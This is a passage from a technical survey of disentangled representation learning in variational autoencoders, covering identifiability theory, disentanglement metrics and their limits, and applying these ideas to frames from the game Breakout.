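The proof reduces every case to the rotated Gaussian. It converts each factor to its percentile, which is uniformly distributed, and then to the matching value of a standard Gaussian. It then multiplies by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries, and reverses the two conversions. For example, if the paddle and ball positions are uniform between 0 and 1, a paddle at 0.84 and a ball at 0.5 convert to Gaussian values of about 1 and 0. A suitable matrix turns these into 0.71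 and 0.71, which convert back to 0.76 and 0.76. The new pair is again uniform on the square, and both of its entries depend on both objects. Infinitely many matrices work, and each gives a different f.

Suppose a method finds a latent vector that separates the factors z perfectly. The same vector is entangled with respect to f(z), and a world whose real factors were f(z) would have produced the same frames. A method that receives only frames must therefore fail in at least one of these worlds. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

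A similar result was already known in independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent signals from mixtures of them. When the mixing is linear, the signals can be recovered if at most one is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that recovery fails when the mixing is nonlinear. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), infinitely many solutions with independent components exist unless the problem has additional structure. Locatello and colleagues credit the 1999 work and say their new contribution is to explicitly construct latent vectors that are completely entangled with each other.

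The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real images may come from processes with a structure that a method can exploit. Success then requires inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) both in the method, so that it settles on particular solutions, and in the data, so that those solutions are the true ones. The team trained more than 12,000 models to see how far existing biases go, which the next section covers. Game frames certainly have structure, so in practice a VAE's success depends on which preferences it has and whether the game matches them.

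### How the encoder's noise picks the axes

In the example above, D′ matches D only if the encoder can rotate its clouds too. The standard encoder can't always do this, because it outputs no correlations and so its clouds are ellipses aligned with the axes. If the best cloud for a frame is narrow in p and wide in b, its rotated version is a tilted ellipse, which the encoder can't represent.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace the VAE's preference for particular axes to the encoder being restricted to untilted clouds. They prove that rotating the latent space doesn't change the likelihood when the prior is round, and doesn't change the ELBO either if the encoder is free to rotate its clouds. They call this preference an accident because they assume researchers adopted untilted clouds mainly for ease of computation.

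The mechanism depends on noise in the latent vector, which shifts the decoded image and adds reconstruction error. A dimension with a strong effect on the pixels therefore needs noise with a small spread σ. The KL penalty for a small spread is roughly −ln σ for each dimension that carries information, so fixing the total penalty fixes the product of the spreads.

Rolínek and colleagues work through a linear decoder with two inputs, x and y, and three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in x adds 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 units of squared error per unit of variance, whereas noise in y adds only 3. If the two variances must multiply to 1, the lowest total error is 24.5, reached when the variances of x and y are in the ratio 3 to 50. After the inputs are rotated by 45 degrees, the error per unit of variance is 30.5 for one input and 22.5 for the other, and the lowest total error is 52.4. Both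 versions rebuild images equally well without noise, but with noise the rotated one has more than twice the error, so training moves away from it.

The error is lowest when the decoder is locally orthogonal. This means that, for every pair of dimensions, multiplying the pixel changes from a small step in one by the changes in the same pixels from a small step in the other gives products that sum to zero. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, when the KL budget and the noise-free reconstruction are held fixed, every minimum of the noise-induced loss has this property at every training image. Principal component analysis (PCA) also produces orthogonal directions, so they describe the VAE as performing PCA locally.

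They tested the explanation by letting the encoder output tilted clouds. On dSprites, the set of simple white shapes, the usual beta-VAE scored 0.33 on a separation measure that runs from 0 to 1. The tilted version scored 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder with no noise. The tilted version's decoder was also almost as far from orthogonal as a random one. This is good evidence that the untilted clouds cause the preference. But 0.33 is a low score, and it varied a lot between runs, so the preference doesn't reliably lead to the true factors even on very simple images.

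The researchers also acknowledge that the theory assumes each dimension is either precise or ignored, which held for most of training in their experiments. They note too that it concerns how the decoder affects pixels, so it doesn't directly favour statistically independent features.

### When the preferred axes are the true factors

The preferred axes coincide with the paddle and the ball only if the two objects affect the pixels in orthogonal ways and by different amounts. Their effects are mostly orthogonal because the objects occupy different pixels except when they touch.

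The second condition is doubtful. A small sideways step changes only the pixels at an object's left and right edges. If the ball and the paddle are equally tall and bright and move over equal ranges, their movements affect the image equally. In the worked example, this would make both coefficients 50, and no rotation would change them. Horizontal and vertical position had the same problem in the account by Burgess and colleagues.

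Skilled play makes this worse. With the correlation of 0.9 from the earlier example, a has variance 1.9 and c has variance 0.1. These are then the principal components, so a VAE, at least one with a linear decoder, would favour the mixed features over the separate ones.

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) prove in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* that independent factors can be separated without labels under two assumptions. The first is that the factors are clearly non-Gaussian. The second is local isometry, which means that a small step in the factors produces a step of the same size in the image, whatever the direction and wherever it starts. Formally, JᵀJ = I, where J is the matrix of pixel changes per unit step in each factor.

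Each assumption rules out one kind of false solution. The scrambling functions in the impossibility proof stretch some regions of the latent space and squeeze others, which breaks local isometry. Rotations preserve local isometry, but they mix the factors, and mixing non-Gaussian variables makes them more Gaussian. For example, the total of two dice is more often 7 than 2, even though a single die is equally likely to land on any face. An algorithm can therefore look for the rotation whose outputs are least Gaussian. Horan and colleagues combine two existing algorithms, one to recover the factors up to a rotation and one to find that rotation. Their proof allows the true factors to be rescaled first, so the units used to measure a position don't matter.

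On 3,000 images of a white square at random positions, similar to a game with one moving object, the method recovered the horizontal and vertical positions. It also worked on eight sets of realistic synthetic images. In one set, pictures of a cat that varied in fur colour and pose, the recovered features correlated at 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for one ordinary autoencoder. Across the eight sets, the baseline autoencoders, which included a beta-VAE, did no better than PCA. Horan and colleagues did not tune these baselines exhaustively, so this is weak evidence about the best a VAE could do. It does show that a standard VAE can do no better than PCA even when the data meet the conditions for a guarantee.

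Breakout frames only partly meet the conditions. The moving objects fit local isometry, but the bricks don't, because a brick is either present or gone, with nothing in between. The factors also aren't independent when the agent plays well. Finally, the proof assumes unlimited data. A sample of 3,000 images is dense for two factors, but the same density for four factors would take about nine million, and Horan and colleagues warn that methods of this type are difficult to run on millions of images.

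*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) drops the requirement that factors be independent. It defines factors as variables whose effects on the image are orthogonal at every point, the property that VAE training encourages. It also requires that any interaction between factors be visible when the factors vary one at a time. The paper proves that images determine independent factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each, if at most one factor is Gaussian. The result also holds for dependent factors if every combination of factor values can occur.

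Simon and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a ball on a field. The ball's position can be described by horizontal and vertical distances or by a radius and an angle, and both pairs are orthogonal. On a rectangular field, every combination of horizontal and vertical distance is possible, but the largest possible radius depends on the angle, so the condition selects the first pair. On a ring-shaped running track, it would select the radius and angle, which is probably also how a runner would describe a position. This agreement with intuition is encouraging, but under this condition what counts as a factor depends on which frames are possible.

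The result shows that unsupervised disentanglement is possible for a restricted class of generative models, though Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the claim that it is impossible. The impossibility theorem still holds for arbitrary generative models, most of which they exclude by definition. Whether a game belongs to the remaining class has to be checked. In Breakout, some combinations are impossible because the ball can't be inside an intact brick. The paddle could in principle be anywhere while the ball is at the far left, but a skilled agent's recordings would contain few frames with the paddle far from the ball.

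### Side information

Another approach, the identifiable VAE (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues, gives the model an extra variable u recorded with each image, such as a class label, the time or the previous observation. It replaces the fixed prior p(z) with p(z|u), and the latent dimensions must be independent given u.

The paddle and ball show why this helps. Suppose that in one part of the game the paddle's position has a variance of 4 and the ball's a variance of 1. The covariance of a and c is then ½(1 − 4) = −1.5, so they are no longer independent, and a model that requires independence can rule them out. The rotation remains possible only if the two variances are equal for every value of u. For example, if u changes only the means, the covariance stays at zero. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this exception exists for Gaussian variables.

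The general guarantee requires that different latent vectors produce different noise-free images and that u change the latent distributions in sufficiently varied ways. With n latent dimensions, each described by k quantities that depend on u, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 suitable values of u. For example, ten dimensions whose mean and variance both change would need 21. Under some further smoothness conditions, the iVAE then recovers the true variables up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each.

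Khemakhem and colleagues tested this on artificial signals divided into 40 time segments, using the segment number as u. With five signals, the iVAE's features had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE, a beta-VAE and a beta-TCVAE with the same architecture failed to recover them. Because the data were generated to satisfy the theorem, the test confirms that training can reach the solution but doesn't show that natural data have the required form. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee also needs unlimited data, an infinitely flexible decoder, an encoder family that contains the true posterior, and training that reaches the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim for discrete observations after finding an error in the proof.

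An agent's recordings offer several candidates for u without human labelling, including the frame's number in the game, the score and the previous frame. The frame number is a poor choice, because in skilled play the two positions remain dependent at any given time. The previous frame is more promising, since much of the dependence between the objects comes from their shared past. But the theorem requires each factor to still vary once u is known, and Breakout has so little randomness that the recent frames almost fix the ball's next position.

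The requirement that different latent vectors produce different images also fails for the ball's direction of travel, which a single frame doesn't show.

### Time and the agent's own actions

Ordinary VAE training ignores the order of the frames and the agent's actions, although recorded play contains both. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) proves that, under assumptions about the latent distributions, nonlinear CCA can recover the latent variables from two related views of the data, up to an affine map that may shift, stretch and linearly mix them. Two consecutive frames might provide these views. A linear probe could undo the mixing with the help of labels, so the result guarantees that the information is present, but not that any single dimension follows the paddle.

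Actions can do more to identify factors, because they change some and leave others alone. In *CITRIS*, Lippe, Magliacane and Löwe (2022) train a VAE on image sequences in which outside interventions sometimes change a factor. They prove that the method identifies the factors, or only the affected part of a factor if the intervention doesn't reach all of it. The method must be given the factor that each intervention targets. *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes this input as an index for every time step, with 0 for no intervention.

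To apply CITRIS to Breakout, someone would have to specify that the left and right actions target the paddle. That takes one sentence instead of thousands of labelled frames, but it is still human knowledge about a feature. No action directly moves the ball once it is in play or removes a brick, so CITRIS would place the ball and the bricks together in the part of the latent vector reserved for variables the interventions don't target.

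*BISCUIT* (2023), by Lippe and others, removes the need to name the target. It assumes that at each step, each factor either follows its usual dynamics or is affected by an interaction with the agent. The VAE learns to infer which applies from the action and the previous frame. Its developers report that it accurately identified the factors on three datasets inspired by robotics.

The *BISCUIT UAI Poster* gives two main assumptions: each factor has a distinct pattern of interactions, and its dynamics vary enough, either over time or when an interaction occurs. A collision counts as an interaction, which suits Breakout because the paddle changes the ball's path by hitting it. The paddle responds to left and right at almost every step, while the ball responds only on contact, so the two have distinct patterns. Bricks violate the first assumption because the agent never touches them, so they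 all have the same pattern of no interaction.

The number of actions also limits how many factors can be identified. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of causal generative models, BISCUIT needs at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions to identify n factors, where the brackets mean rounding down. Breakout's four actions would therefore allow at most seven factors. Identifying the 35 variables that Anand and colleagues list for the game would require at least seven actions.

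The guarantee also depends on how the agent behaved while recording the frames. If the agent stood still or always missed the ball, there would be no interactions between them, and the guarantee would not apply to the ball even if it were clearly visible in every frame.

In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues obtain a guarantee from pairs of images taken before and after a random intervention, without knowing what the intervention changed. Consecutive game frames are a poor substitute because the ball moves on its own between them. A researcher with an emulator could do better by saving the game, replaying the same moment with a different action, and comparing the two results, which would differ only in the paddle. To make a similar pair for the ball, the researcher would have to edit the console's memory, which requires knowing which byte holds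 the ball's position.

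## Controlled experiments on images whose factors are known

Identifiability theory gives conditions under which a VAE could recover the true factors, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training does so. Researchers measure this with images they generate themselves. They choose a set of factors, render an image for each combination of values, and train the VAE on the images alone. They then use the known factor values to score how well the latent vector captures the factors.

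### The test images

*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (Estermann, Marks and Yanik, 2020) lists the factor values for two of the most common image sets. dSprites has 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 3 shapes, which makes 737,280 images. Shapes3D shows an object in a plain room. The floor, wall and object each come in 10 colours, and the set has 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 viewing angles, which makes 480,000 images. A third set, Cars3D, contains rendered cars that vary in type, camera height and viewing direction.

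Like dSprites, Shapes3D contains every combination of its factors, so the factors are uncorrelated, unlike the positions of the paddle and ball in skilled Breakout play. A good score on these images is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on game frames, but a poor score is a serious reason to doubt that it will.

Higgins et al. showed in 2017 that a beta-VAE could find the factors of dSprites without supervision. They also proposed the first score for how well a model does this, now called the BetaVAE score. The researcher generates pairs of images that share one factor while the others vary, then trains a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the differences between the images' latent vectors. The score is the classifier's accuracy.

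Locatello and colleagues later objected to the common practice of trying several settings and showing that one of them scores well with a particular random seed (the number that determines the initial weights and the random draws in training). This shows that a good model exists, but gives someone without labels no way to find it.

### The Mutual Information Gap and its rivals

The Mutual Information Gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed alongside beta-TCVAE, is one of the most widely used scores. For each factor v, it compares the two latent dimensions that carry the most information about v:

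gap(v) = ( I(z₁; v) − I(z₂; v) ) / H(v)

Here z₁ and z₂ are those two dimensions, I is mutual information, and H(v) is the entropy of the factor, the amount of information needed to specify its value. The MIG is the average gap over all factors and ranges from 0 to 1.

For example, if a paddle can be in four equally likely positions, H(v) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If dimension 4 gives the position exactly and the other dimensions carry no information about it, the gap is 1. If dimension 4 carries 1.1 nats and dimension 7 carries 0.3, the gap is 0.58. If dimension 4 shows only which half of the screen the paddle is in, and dimension 7 shows where it is within that half, each carries 0.69 nats. The gap is then 0, even though together they give the exact position.

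Estermann and colleagues point out that the MIG penalises a factor that is spread over several dimensions, but not a dimension that mixes several factors. For example, a single dimension with sixteen distinct values could encode every combination of four paddle positions and four ball positions. It would carry 1.39 nats of information about each object's position, and if the other dimensions carried none, the MIG would be at its maximum of 1.

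DCI Disentanglement covers this case. The researcher trains a model to predict each factor from the latent vector and records how much each dimension contributes to each prediction. A dimension scores high if it contributes mainly to predicting one factor. The dimension that mixes paddle and ball would score 0 if those were the only factors, while the two dimensions that share the paddle's position would both score 1. Each example therefore scores high on one of the two measures and low on the other.

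*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) sorts the scores into two families. The first contains the BetaVAE score and the similar FactorVAE score, which need interventions, meaning that the researcher must be able to generate images with one factor held fixed. The FactorVAE score identifies the dimension that varies least across such images. The second family contains MIG, DCI Disentanglement, SAP and Modularity, which start from a table of how strongly each dimension relates to each factor and reduce it to one number. SAP measures how much better the best dimension predicts a factor than the second best does, and Modularity measures whether each dimension depends on at most one factor.

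Locatello and colleagues found that all these scores except Modularity rank models in broadly similar ways on dSprites, but agree only mildly on several other data sets. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), for example, compares eight methods. On Cars3D, the FactorVAE method, which penalises total correlation using an extra network, had a FactorVAE score of 0.91 but a DCI score of 0.16. The paper's own method came first by DCI and fourth by FactorVAE score, so the choice of score could change which method a reader would use. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) still describes the field as lacking a standard metric.

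All of these scores also depend on the list of factors. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, give the example of colour, which people can describe by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A VAE that learned one description would score lower if the list used the other, though both are equally valid. Estermann and colleagues found such a mismatch on Shapes3D, where they obtained models that used two dimensions each for the colours of the floor, wall and object. This lowered the MIG, but they argue that the representation is still disentangled because each dimension represents only one factor.

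A low score can also mean that the separate features exist but don't lie along the axes. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) describes a way to estimate directions in the latent space and compute the MIG along them. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most VAE variants scored higher along these directions than along the ordinary dimensions, which fits the rotation problem from the theory section. This matters when reading an agent's latent vector because latent traversals normally follow the axes and would miss a feature that lies between them.

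Some factors are hard to represent in any single dimension. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) reports a beta-VAE trained on dSprites with β = 10 and scored with InfoMEC, a newer set of metrics. Pairs of factors that included rotation were recovered worst. Rotation is cyclic, so a full turn returns a shape to where it began, but a latent dimension is a line with two ends. Rotational symmetry also depends on the shape, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn but a heart doesn't. It is therefore unclear what a perfect single dimension for rotation would look like.

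### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues ran the largest early test of whether researchers can rely on these methods. They compared the beta-VAE, Burgess and colleagues' version of it with a rising capacity target, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE, and two versions of DIP-VAE, which pushes the overall distribution of latent vectors towards independent dimensions. They used seven data sets: dSprites, Cars3D, Shapes3D, SmallNORB (photographs of toys), and three modified versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*.

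Each method had six settings of its regularisation strength, such as the value of β, and the team trained every combination with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All had ten latent dimensions and the same network design, so that differences in score would come from the objective, the strength setting or the seed. Reproducing the experiments takes about two and a half years on one graphics processor.

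The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. A good run with a poor setting often beat a poor run with a good setting. In a simple regression predicting each model's score, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the seed. Two researchers could therefore train the same VAE on the same frames with the same settings, and one might find a dimension that encodes only the paddle while the other finds a mixture.

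The study's team fixed the six strengths in advance to avoid tuning towards the scores, and acknowledges that a particular method might have done better with other values. But the spread between seeds doesn't depend on that choice in the same way, and later work has found it again. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports DCI scores between 0.157 and 0.471 for a beta-VAE on dSprites when only the seed changed. In the same evaluation, though, the standard VAE, beta-TCVAE and FactorVAE varied little between seeds, and all the methods were steadier on Shapes3D than the beta-VAE was on dSprites.

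Locatello and colleagues then asked whether a researcher could pick out the good models. They first tried quantities that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation. None had a consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores, so a sharp reconstruction does not indicate that the dimensions are separate.

They also tested whether good settings carry over from one data set to another. In each trial, they picked a seed, metric and data set at random and found the method and strength that scored highest there. They then compared a model with those settings but a different seed to a model chosen at random. The table gives the share of 10,000 trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well as the random choice, so about 50 per cent would mean that choosing had not helped.

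| | Same metric | Random metric |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Random different data set | 59.3% | 54.9% |

The 80.7 per cent figure applies to a researcher who already has labels for the images of interest. The lower row applies to someone who trains a VAE on Breakout frames with the β that worked best on dSprites. Even when the metric stays the same, the borrowed setting is only slightly better than a guess, and it can't be used to tell a good seed from a bad one. The one strong exception was the transfer between dSprites and a version of it that differs only in colour.

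Several of the methods penalise dependence between latent dimensions, and they succeed for the vectors sampled during training. But researchers usually read the encoder's means instead, and the total correlation of the means generally rose as regularisation grew stronger. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because its objective directly removes correlation between the means. The total correlation of the means can rise when a nearly collapsed dimension has tiny means that closely follow another dimension's. Sampling noise hides this link during training, but it is visible in a plot of the means.

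The team also tested the common claim that disentangled vectors let a later classifier learn from fewer labelled examples. They divided a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000, and models with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably have higher ratios. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, and that they did not test interpretability.

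### Choosing a model by agreement between seeds

Duan and colleagues at DeepMind gave the strongest reply to this pessimism with a method called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR). It assumes that disentangled representations are alike, while entangled ones differ from each other. The first assumption rests on an analysis by Rolínek and colleagues, which implies that successful VAEs trained on the same images should learn the same axes, apart from their order and sign. If so, a researcher can train several VAEs with different seeds and prefer the ones whose axes match.

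To compare two models, the program measures how strongly each dimension of the first relates to each dimension of the second across the images. It ignores signs and leaves out collapsed dimensions, which it identifies by a KL term below 0.01 nats. Each remaining dimension contributes

r² / (sum of its relations to all dimensions of the other model)

where r is its strongest relation. The score for the pair is the average contribution, and a model's UDR is the median over its pairs.

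If two models each have two active dimensions, and each dimension in one matches exactly one dimension in the other with a correlation of 1, the score is 1. If the second model's axes are instead rotated by 45 degrees, as in the earlier paddle and ball example, every correlation is 0.71, each contribution is 0.5 / 1.41, and the score drops to 0.35. The two models still contain the same information, so the drop comes only from the choice of axes.

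Duan and colleagues evaluated 5,400 models on dSprites, Shapes3D and Cars3D. For the two data sets with full labels, they used models that Locatello and colleagues had trained. On those two, the average rank correlation between UDR and the label-based scores was 0.54 among models with the same settings and 0.60 across all settings. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed among themselves, even though it uses no labels. It also worked reasonably well with only five comparisons per model.

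In some cases UDR, the label-free score, seems to have measured disentanglement better than the FactorVAE score. A beta-TCVAE and a beta-VAE had nearly equal FactorVAE scores, 0.774 and 0.751, but their UDRs were 0.444 and 0.607. Duan and colleagues looked at the traversals and found the beta-VAE clearly more disentangled. UDR also correlated at 0.56 with how quickly an agent built on the representations learned its task.

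But agreement between seeds shows only that the data and the objective favour one solution. If every seed led to the mixed paddle-and-ball dimensions described earlier, UDR would be high, but a researcher looking for "paddle position" would still not find it. Duan and colleagues consider it an advantage that UDR doesn't depend on a fixed list of features. This is reasonable if the aim is any stable set of features, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular feature is present.

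They acknowledge two further weaknesses. A single good model among poor ones gets a low score, because its representation doesn't match theirs. UDR also doesn't penalise models that leave out factors, and often ranks them above models that find all of them.

Estermann and colleagues showed how serious the second weakness is by using UDR to steer training. Their program kept a population of 56 settings, trained five seeds of a beta-TCVAE for each, and regularly replaced the lowest-UDR settings with altered copies of the best. The best models agreed very closely, as intended, but they had learned only the factors that change the most pixels, and further training added nothing. One model trained on dSprites had a UDR of 0.899 but a MIG of 0.198 and a DCI score of 0.210. Its active dimensions encoded horizontal and vertical position and left out size, shape and rotation.

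A model that captured two of the five factors perfectly and nothing else would have a MIG of only 0.4, so missing factors account for much of the low score. This bias is unfortunate for an agent's frames, because a group of VAEs that all encode the bricks and the paddle and omit the ball could easily outrank a group that also encodes the ball, but less cleanly.

Estermann and colleagues found a partial remedy. After the first round of training, they sort the images by the values of the active dimensions and keep only a subset in which those values barely change, so the next round has to encode something else. In their example, the first round found position, the second found size, and the third found rotation and shape. They then train a final model using the latent values from all rounds as labels.

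On dSprites and Shapes3D, the final models had much higher average scores than the six standard methods, and their scores varied less between runs. They came close to models trained with the true labels. But the final dSprites model shown in the paper encodes only size and the two positions, as does the model trained on true labels. Applying the method to a game would require many frames in which the prominent features stay nearly constant while the others vary. A recording of Breakout might contain enough frames with the same bricks and paddle position, but only if it were very long.

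More recent work has continued to look for substitutes for labels. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses UDR to choose settings for autoencoders trained on a language model's internal values. On the two data sets it plots, UDR typically rose and fell with a label-based score, though the paper calls unsupervised selection "a notoriously difficult problem". *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* reports that its traversal-based score, mentioned earlier, agrees well with label-based ones. The method combines several training runs, which makes it less likely that conclusions will be drawn from a single run.

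Another option is to let a vision-language model supply the labels. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for image sequences with many factors, compares scores based on such a model's labels with scores based on the true labels. The scores differ, but their rankings of methods are almost perfectly correlated. This approach is promising for game frames, which are also sequences. However, it brings back an outside judgement about which properties count, and the rankings may agree less for details the model can't see, such as a ball a few pixels wide.

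### Pixel distance and the gridworld

The large study measured how much scores vary but did not explain why some images are easier than others. Two papers from the University of the Witwatersrand trace much of the difference to how much the images overlap pixel by pixel.

Burgess and colleagues pointed out that training places similar frames next to each other, because the decoder may confuse neighbours. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2022) builds on this point and makes similarity precise by defining the perceived distance between two images as the reconstruction loss from mistaking one for the other, usually the average squared difference between their pixels.

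In the standard data sets, this distance happens to track the factors. A shape in dSprites that moves a little still covers most of the same pixels, and one that moves further covers fewer. Frames that are close in position are therefore close in pixels, so a VAE can put them in order. Michlo and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained beta-VAE when they measured distances between the means, between the clouds and between the reconstructed images.

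They also calculated how much each factor in dSprites changes the image on average. The distances were 0.058 and 0.057 for the two positions, 0.025 for size, 0.022 for shape and 0.017 for rotation. Factors entered the latent vector in the same order when Burgess and colleagues gradually raised the capacity. Before training a VAE, a researcher can therefore predict roughly which factors it will favour, given images that differ in one factor at a time.

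The problem arises when objects move in steps as large as themselves. *Accounting for the Sequential Nature of States to Learn Features* (Michlo, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) uses a gridworld, a simple environment in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid. The agent is an 8-by-8-pixel square, and each action moves it 8 pixels up, down, left or right, so its old and new positions share no pixels.

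Moving the square sideways by s pixels changes 16s pixels for s up to 8, since 8s pixels empty and 8s fill. From s = 8 on, the square's old and new positions don't overlap, so the count stays at 128. The table shows how many pixels differ between two frames for three step sizes.

| Cells moved | 1-pixel steps | 4-pixel steps | 8-pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| 2 | 32 | 128 | 128 |
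| 4 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| 7 | 112 | 128 | 128 |

When an object moves in steps of one pixel, a VAE can order its positions along a line by comparing pixels. This fails with steps of eight pixels, because the image of the object in a neighbouring cell is as different as the image of it on the far side of the grid. Confusing the object's position with either one produces the same reconstruction error, so the training objective doesn't favour placing neighbouring positions together in the latent space, or encoding horizontal and vertical position on separate axes.

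To test this, Michlo and colleagues generated images with three such squares and varied the step from 1 to 8 pixels, keeping the number of images constant. They trained a beta-VAE and an Ada-GVAE, a weakly supervised method that Locatello and others introduced in 2020. The Ada-GVAE trains on pairs of images that share some factors. For each pair, the program compares the two clouds dimension by dimension, assumes that the dimensions that differ least encode unchanged factors, and replaces their values in both clouds with the average. If only the paddle moved between two frames, this encourages the change to appear in few dimensions. The method needs no factor labels, but someone has to supply suitable pairs.

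The MIG of both models fell as the steps grew and the overlap shrank. The Ada-GVAE failed even though it has more information than any of the six methods in the large study. In the companion paper, Klein, James and Michlo built a data set called XYSquares from the hardest case, with one red, one green and one blue square on a grid of 8 by 8 positions. A person would immediately name its six factors, the horizontal and vertical positions of each square. Neither method came close to its usual scores, even with the best settings found in a search, and traversals of the beta-VAE did not correspond to any square's position.

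Michlo and colleagues then kept the same images but added a second reconstruction error to the loss, computed after blurring the input and its reconstruction so heavily that squares on opposite sides of the frame overlap. This loss penalizes nearby mistakes less than distant ones, and separation improved significantly for both models. This is good evidence that pixel distance is the cause, because the factors, the images and the network design stayed the same. They conclude that disentanglement in VAEs is "largely accidental", and that a researcher who changes the loss to recover particular factors is supplying supervision.

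As the companion paper notes, rotating the whole latent space doesn't change the distances between points. Pixel distance therefore explains why positions come out in order, but not why they line up with particular dimensions. The untilted clouds that Rolínek and colleagues studied offer an explanation for the alignment.

For an agent's recordings, there is a source of information that pixels lack, which is the order of the frames. Michlo and colleagues assume that frames close together in time are, on average, also close in their factors. They draw three frames from a replay buffer, the stored record of an agent's experience: an anchor a, a later frame p and a still later frame n. A triplet loss then pushes the latent vector of a to be closer to that of p than to that of n:

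ln( 1 + exp( d(a, p) − d(a, n) ) )

Here d is the distance between latent vectors. If d(a, p) is 1 and d(a, n) is 3, the loss is 0.13. If the distances are swapped, it is 2.13. Michlo and colleagues add this loss to the beta-VAE objective, so the decoder still has to reconstruct each frame.

The triplet loss depends only on distances, so on its own it would allow any rotation of the latent space. A second version, which borrows from the Ada-GVAE, therefore finds the dimensions that differ least between the anchor and the latest frame and gives them less weight. Differences between frames then tend to concentrate in a few dimensions.

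An agent moved at random through the gridworld in 8-pixel steps to fill the buffer. The distances learned with triplet loss matched the true distances significantly better than those learned by the plain beta-VAE and the Ada-GVAE. With the encoders frozen, an agent was then trained on their features to reach the opposite corner of the grid. Over 30 runs, both triplet methods beat the baselines. The version with adaptive weights gave the most useful features, and choosing triplets by time worked nearly as well as choosing them by the true positions.

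The repair depends on observations close in time also being similar, as they are for a single square on a random walk. This is less reliable in Breakout. The paddle often returns to a recent position, and the ball reappears somewhere else after a lost life. Only the number of remaining bricks changes in one direction until the wall is cleared, so time order would probably favour that number over the ball's position. Michlo and colleagues also warn that frame skipping, in which the agent sees only some of the game's frames, can remove the overlap between successive observations. Other frames in a long recording may still fill the gaps, since the ball passes through many positions over many games, but a small, fast ball leaves fewer overlapping pairs than a wide paddle.

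## Probing tests against the true state of a game

The gridworld experiments showed that a VAE struggles to put an object's positions in order when the object moves in large jumps. A small ball poses a more basic problem, because the training objective may be higher when the latent vector omits the ball. Both terms of the objective are in nats, so a researcher can estimate before training whether this will happen. After training, the researcher can check the estimate by testing whether the latent vector predicts the ball's true position, which the game console's memory holds for every frame.

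### The price of a small ball

Suppose a white ball covers 2 by 2 pixels of a black frame with three colour channels. The ball accounts for 12 pixel values, each of which is 1 instead of 0. Without information about the ball's position, a decoder minimises its expected error by drawing a nearly black frame, which is off by almost 1 on each of those values. The loss divides the squared error by 2s², where s is the pixel noise, so when s is 1, missing the ball adds about 12/2 = 6 nats to the loss.

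To draw the ball, the decoder needs its position. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels has room for 1,024 balls of this size side by side, so we can assume 1,000 equally likely positions. Identifying one takes ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats of information, and the average KL term can't be lower than the information the latent vector carries. Encoding the ball would therefore add at least 6.9 nats to the KL term and reduce the reconstruction loss by 6, so the total loss is lower if the model leaves the ball out. Encoding an approximate position would raise the total loss even more. Narrowing the ball down to a block of 4 by 4 pixels adds 5.5 nats to the KL term, but the decoder can then draw only a faint grey patch, which reduces the reconstruction loss by 1.5.

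An 8 by 8 sprite changes 192 values, so encoding its place saves 96 nats for the same 6.9. Lowering the pixel noise also rescues the ball. At s = 0.1, missing it costs 600 nats. In general, an object that changes n pixel values by an amount c, and that may be in any of N places, is worth encoding when

n c² / 2s² > β ln N

| Object | Nats saved at noise 1 | Nats saved at noise 0.1 | Nats to encode its place |
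|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 ball, white on black | 6 | 600 | 6.9 |
| 2 by 2 ball, half the contrast | 1.5 | 150 | 6.9 |
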